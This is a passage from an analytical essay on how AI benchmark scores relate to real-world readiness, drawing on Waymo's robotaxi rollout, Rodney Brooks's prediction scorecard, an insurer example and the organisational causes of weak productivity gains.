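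Crash statistics also leave out other harms. Driverless cars in San Francisco have driven into fire scenes and stopped on the hoses, and firefighters could not talk to them as they would to a human driver. In July 2026, Waymo's cars contributed to an hours-long traffic jam after people gathered to watch fireworks. Two months earlier, the company had pulled back from driving on freeways after several safety incidents.

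The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the fleet expands, the cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle, which is what the third law of AI predicts. The cars may still be improving. If incidents per mile halve while the distance driven triples, the total number of incidents rises by half.

Driverless taxis therefore arrived much later than executives had promised, and with the kind of limits Brooks recommends, such as restricted areas and people on call. But they did arrive, although the long tail of rare situations remains. Kapoor and colleagues also cite driverless cars, as a useful technology that people are holding back even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

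### Brooks's scorecard

In January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most of the predictions give a "not before" date.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| A new "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, widely accepted as such in 2023 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
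| A robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | 14 cities in September 2026 |
| A driverless taxi that goes anywhere within its area of a major US city | Not before 2032 | A similar service in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote help |

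Brooks thinks his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. His record is far better than the executives'. But a "not before" prediction can fail only if the event happens early, so a pessimist who wrote "not before 2040" beside every item would also have a nearly perfect score today. Brooks's record is therefore good evidence that the hype was wrong, but weaker evidence that he can predict how long things take.

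He also judges his taxi predictions generously. In mid-2026 he declared the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early, and made it easier to fail by counting services with remote operators. He hasn't counted those services when judging his prediction for 2032. If he did, that prediction would be close to failing by eight years, although he points out that Waymo still chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door.

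The early prediction has also become riskier. Brooks expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and thought it couldn't grow fivefold to 50 in 2027. Starting from 14 cities, it would need to grow 3.6-fold. If Waymo keeps adding cities at the rate of this year's first eight months, it will reach 50 in 2029, but if it keeps growing by the same percentage, it will reach 50 in the summer of 2027. Brooks will probably still be right, because each city needs cars, depots and staff.

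### From taxis to claims

Driving is harder to automate than office work in some ways. A car has to act within a fraction of a second and can't undo a collision, while an insurance claim can wait. A taxi company also has to build cars and open depots in each new city, whereas an insurer can give a model to every office on the same day. Self-driving cars of the last decade also had little general knowledge. Brooks once had to stand in front of a Waymo that kept trying to squeeze past a delivery lorry on his steep street, when any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round. A current language model would probably understand it too if someone described the scene, but it might not notice the problem in time from a car's cameras.

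Driving is also easier to get right because it is one task with the same aim every time. A car that doesn't know what to do can often stop, and someone will soon notice it. Crashes are hard to hide, and American companies have to report them, so analysts can compare the number per mile with that of human drivers. No authority collects the number of wrong refusals per million insurance claims, and many customers never find out that their refusal was wrong. Waymo could therefore prove its cars' safety in a way the insurer can't yet.

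So language models may become ready for autonomous use faster than cars did, but it will be harder to tell when they have. Brooks expects boxes to matter here as well. He predicts that in the ten years to 2036, developers will surround language models with mechanisms that restrict what they can do, and that competition will centre on those mechanisms. For the insurer, a box might be a limit on the size of payments or a list of claim types the model may handle.

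### Improving what can be scored

Rising scores can also mislead developers about where to put their effort. Suppose the insurer's model reaches the right verdict on 86% of claims and writes an acceptable letter on half, and that the two are independent. It then gets both right on 43% of claims. The benchmark measures only verdicts, so the developer works on those and raises the score to 95%, but the share of claims with both right rises only to 47.5%. If the developer had instead improved the letters from 50% to 70%, that share would have reached 60%, while the score would have stayed at 86%.

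Kapoor and colleagues describe a widening gap between checkable and open-ended work, which fits this worry but doesn't prove it. Open-ended work may be harder to train for, whatever developers are aiming at. METR's maintainers also found that one new model's main improvement was in code quality, which the benchmark didn't score, so developers don't work only on what raises a score.

Building a harder benchmark, the usual remedy, helps if the new test is closer to the job, as when FrontierCode began to grade whether maintainers would accept a change. A test that is only more difficult can make the problem worse. If the insurer's benchmark just made its verdicts trickier, developers would have a new reason to neglect the letters. Buyers benefit when developers compete on a good measure. For driverless taxis, Brooks thinks the key measure is how often people have to intervene, because it determines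 whether the business makes money. A developer can't improve that figure much without improving the service.

### Scores and economic effects

Economic effects have lagged behind benchmark scores. Epoch AI's work suggests this is partly because benchmark tasks leave out much of what an employee does.

*The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) offers evidence for a different reason. In nearly every company whose executives Mollick has spoken to, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI than they were a year before, but the company as a whole has seen political infighting and no general boom in productivity. Mollick attributes much of this to the design of AI systems, which let one person direct one or more agents but do little for groups.

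Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four spent on work and six spent waiting for legal advice, approvals and other departments. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 weeks, so it is about 1.6 times faster overall. Even if the work were instant, the project would still take six weeks. A better model therefore gains the company very little until someone shortens the waits.

Mollick's figures come from conversations with companies that adopted AI aggressively, so they don't describe the average firm. But if the teams gained even a fraction of what he reports, weak models can't fully explain the weak effects. Nor can organisational obstacles, because the best models failed to produce acceptable work on Epoch AI's own office tasks, which needed no approvals. The right response depends on the cause. An insurer whose model writes bad letters should wait for a better model,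 but if good letters sit for a week in a manager's inbox, it should change its procedures.

### Three claims about scores

Critics of benchmarks often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that scores overstate present readiness has the most support, at least when people read a score as the share of a job that a model can do. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed its tests, and people who used medical chatbots did far worse than the chatbots did alone. But not every test overstates readiness. A faulty answer key or a lack of tools can make a model look worse than it is, and OpenAI's agents behaved more safely in real use than in safety tests.

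The evidence is mixed on whether scores also overstate the rate of progress, partly because the answer depends on the scale. When a score rises from 80% to 90% and then to 95%, the gain shrinks from ten points to five, but the error rate halves both times. OpenAI's and Google's internal figures suggest that models' ability to do real research work has grown more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts implied. METR's maintainer study pointed the same way, but its estimate was too uncertain to rely on. Even if progress is slower on real work than on benchmarks, it can still be very fast. The share of freelance projects that AI can complete rose more than sixfold in eight months. To compare the two rates properly, evaluators would have to test successive models on both a benchmark and a fixed sample of real work, graded each time by people with the same standards.

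The third claim, that scores are uninformative about readiness, is false. The two models at the top of Epoch AI's index also did best on its office tasks. Low scores can be especially informative. Suppose that one model in ten is ready for a job, that every ready model passes a certain benchmark, and that 30% of the others pass too. A model that fails is not ready. A model that passes has a 27% chance of being ready, up from 10%, which is enough to justify a trial but not to let it work alone. A pass is more informative when more of the job depends on the model. In the Oxford trial, where the result depended heavily on what people typed and how they interpreted the replies, exam scores were almost useless as a guide.
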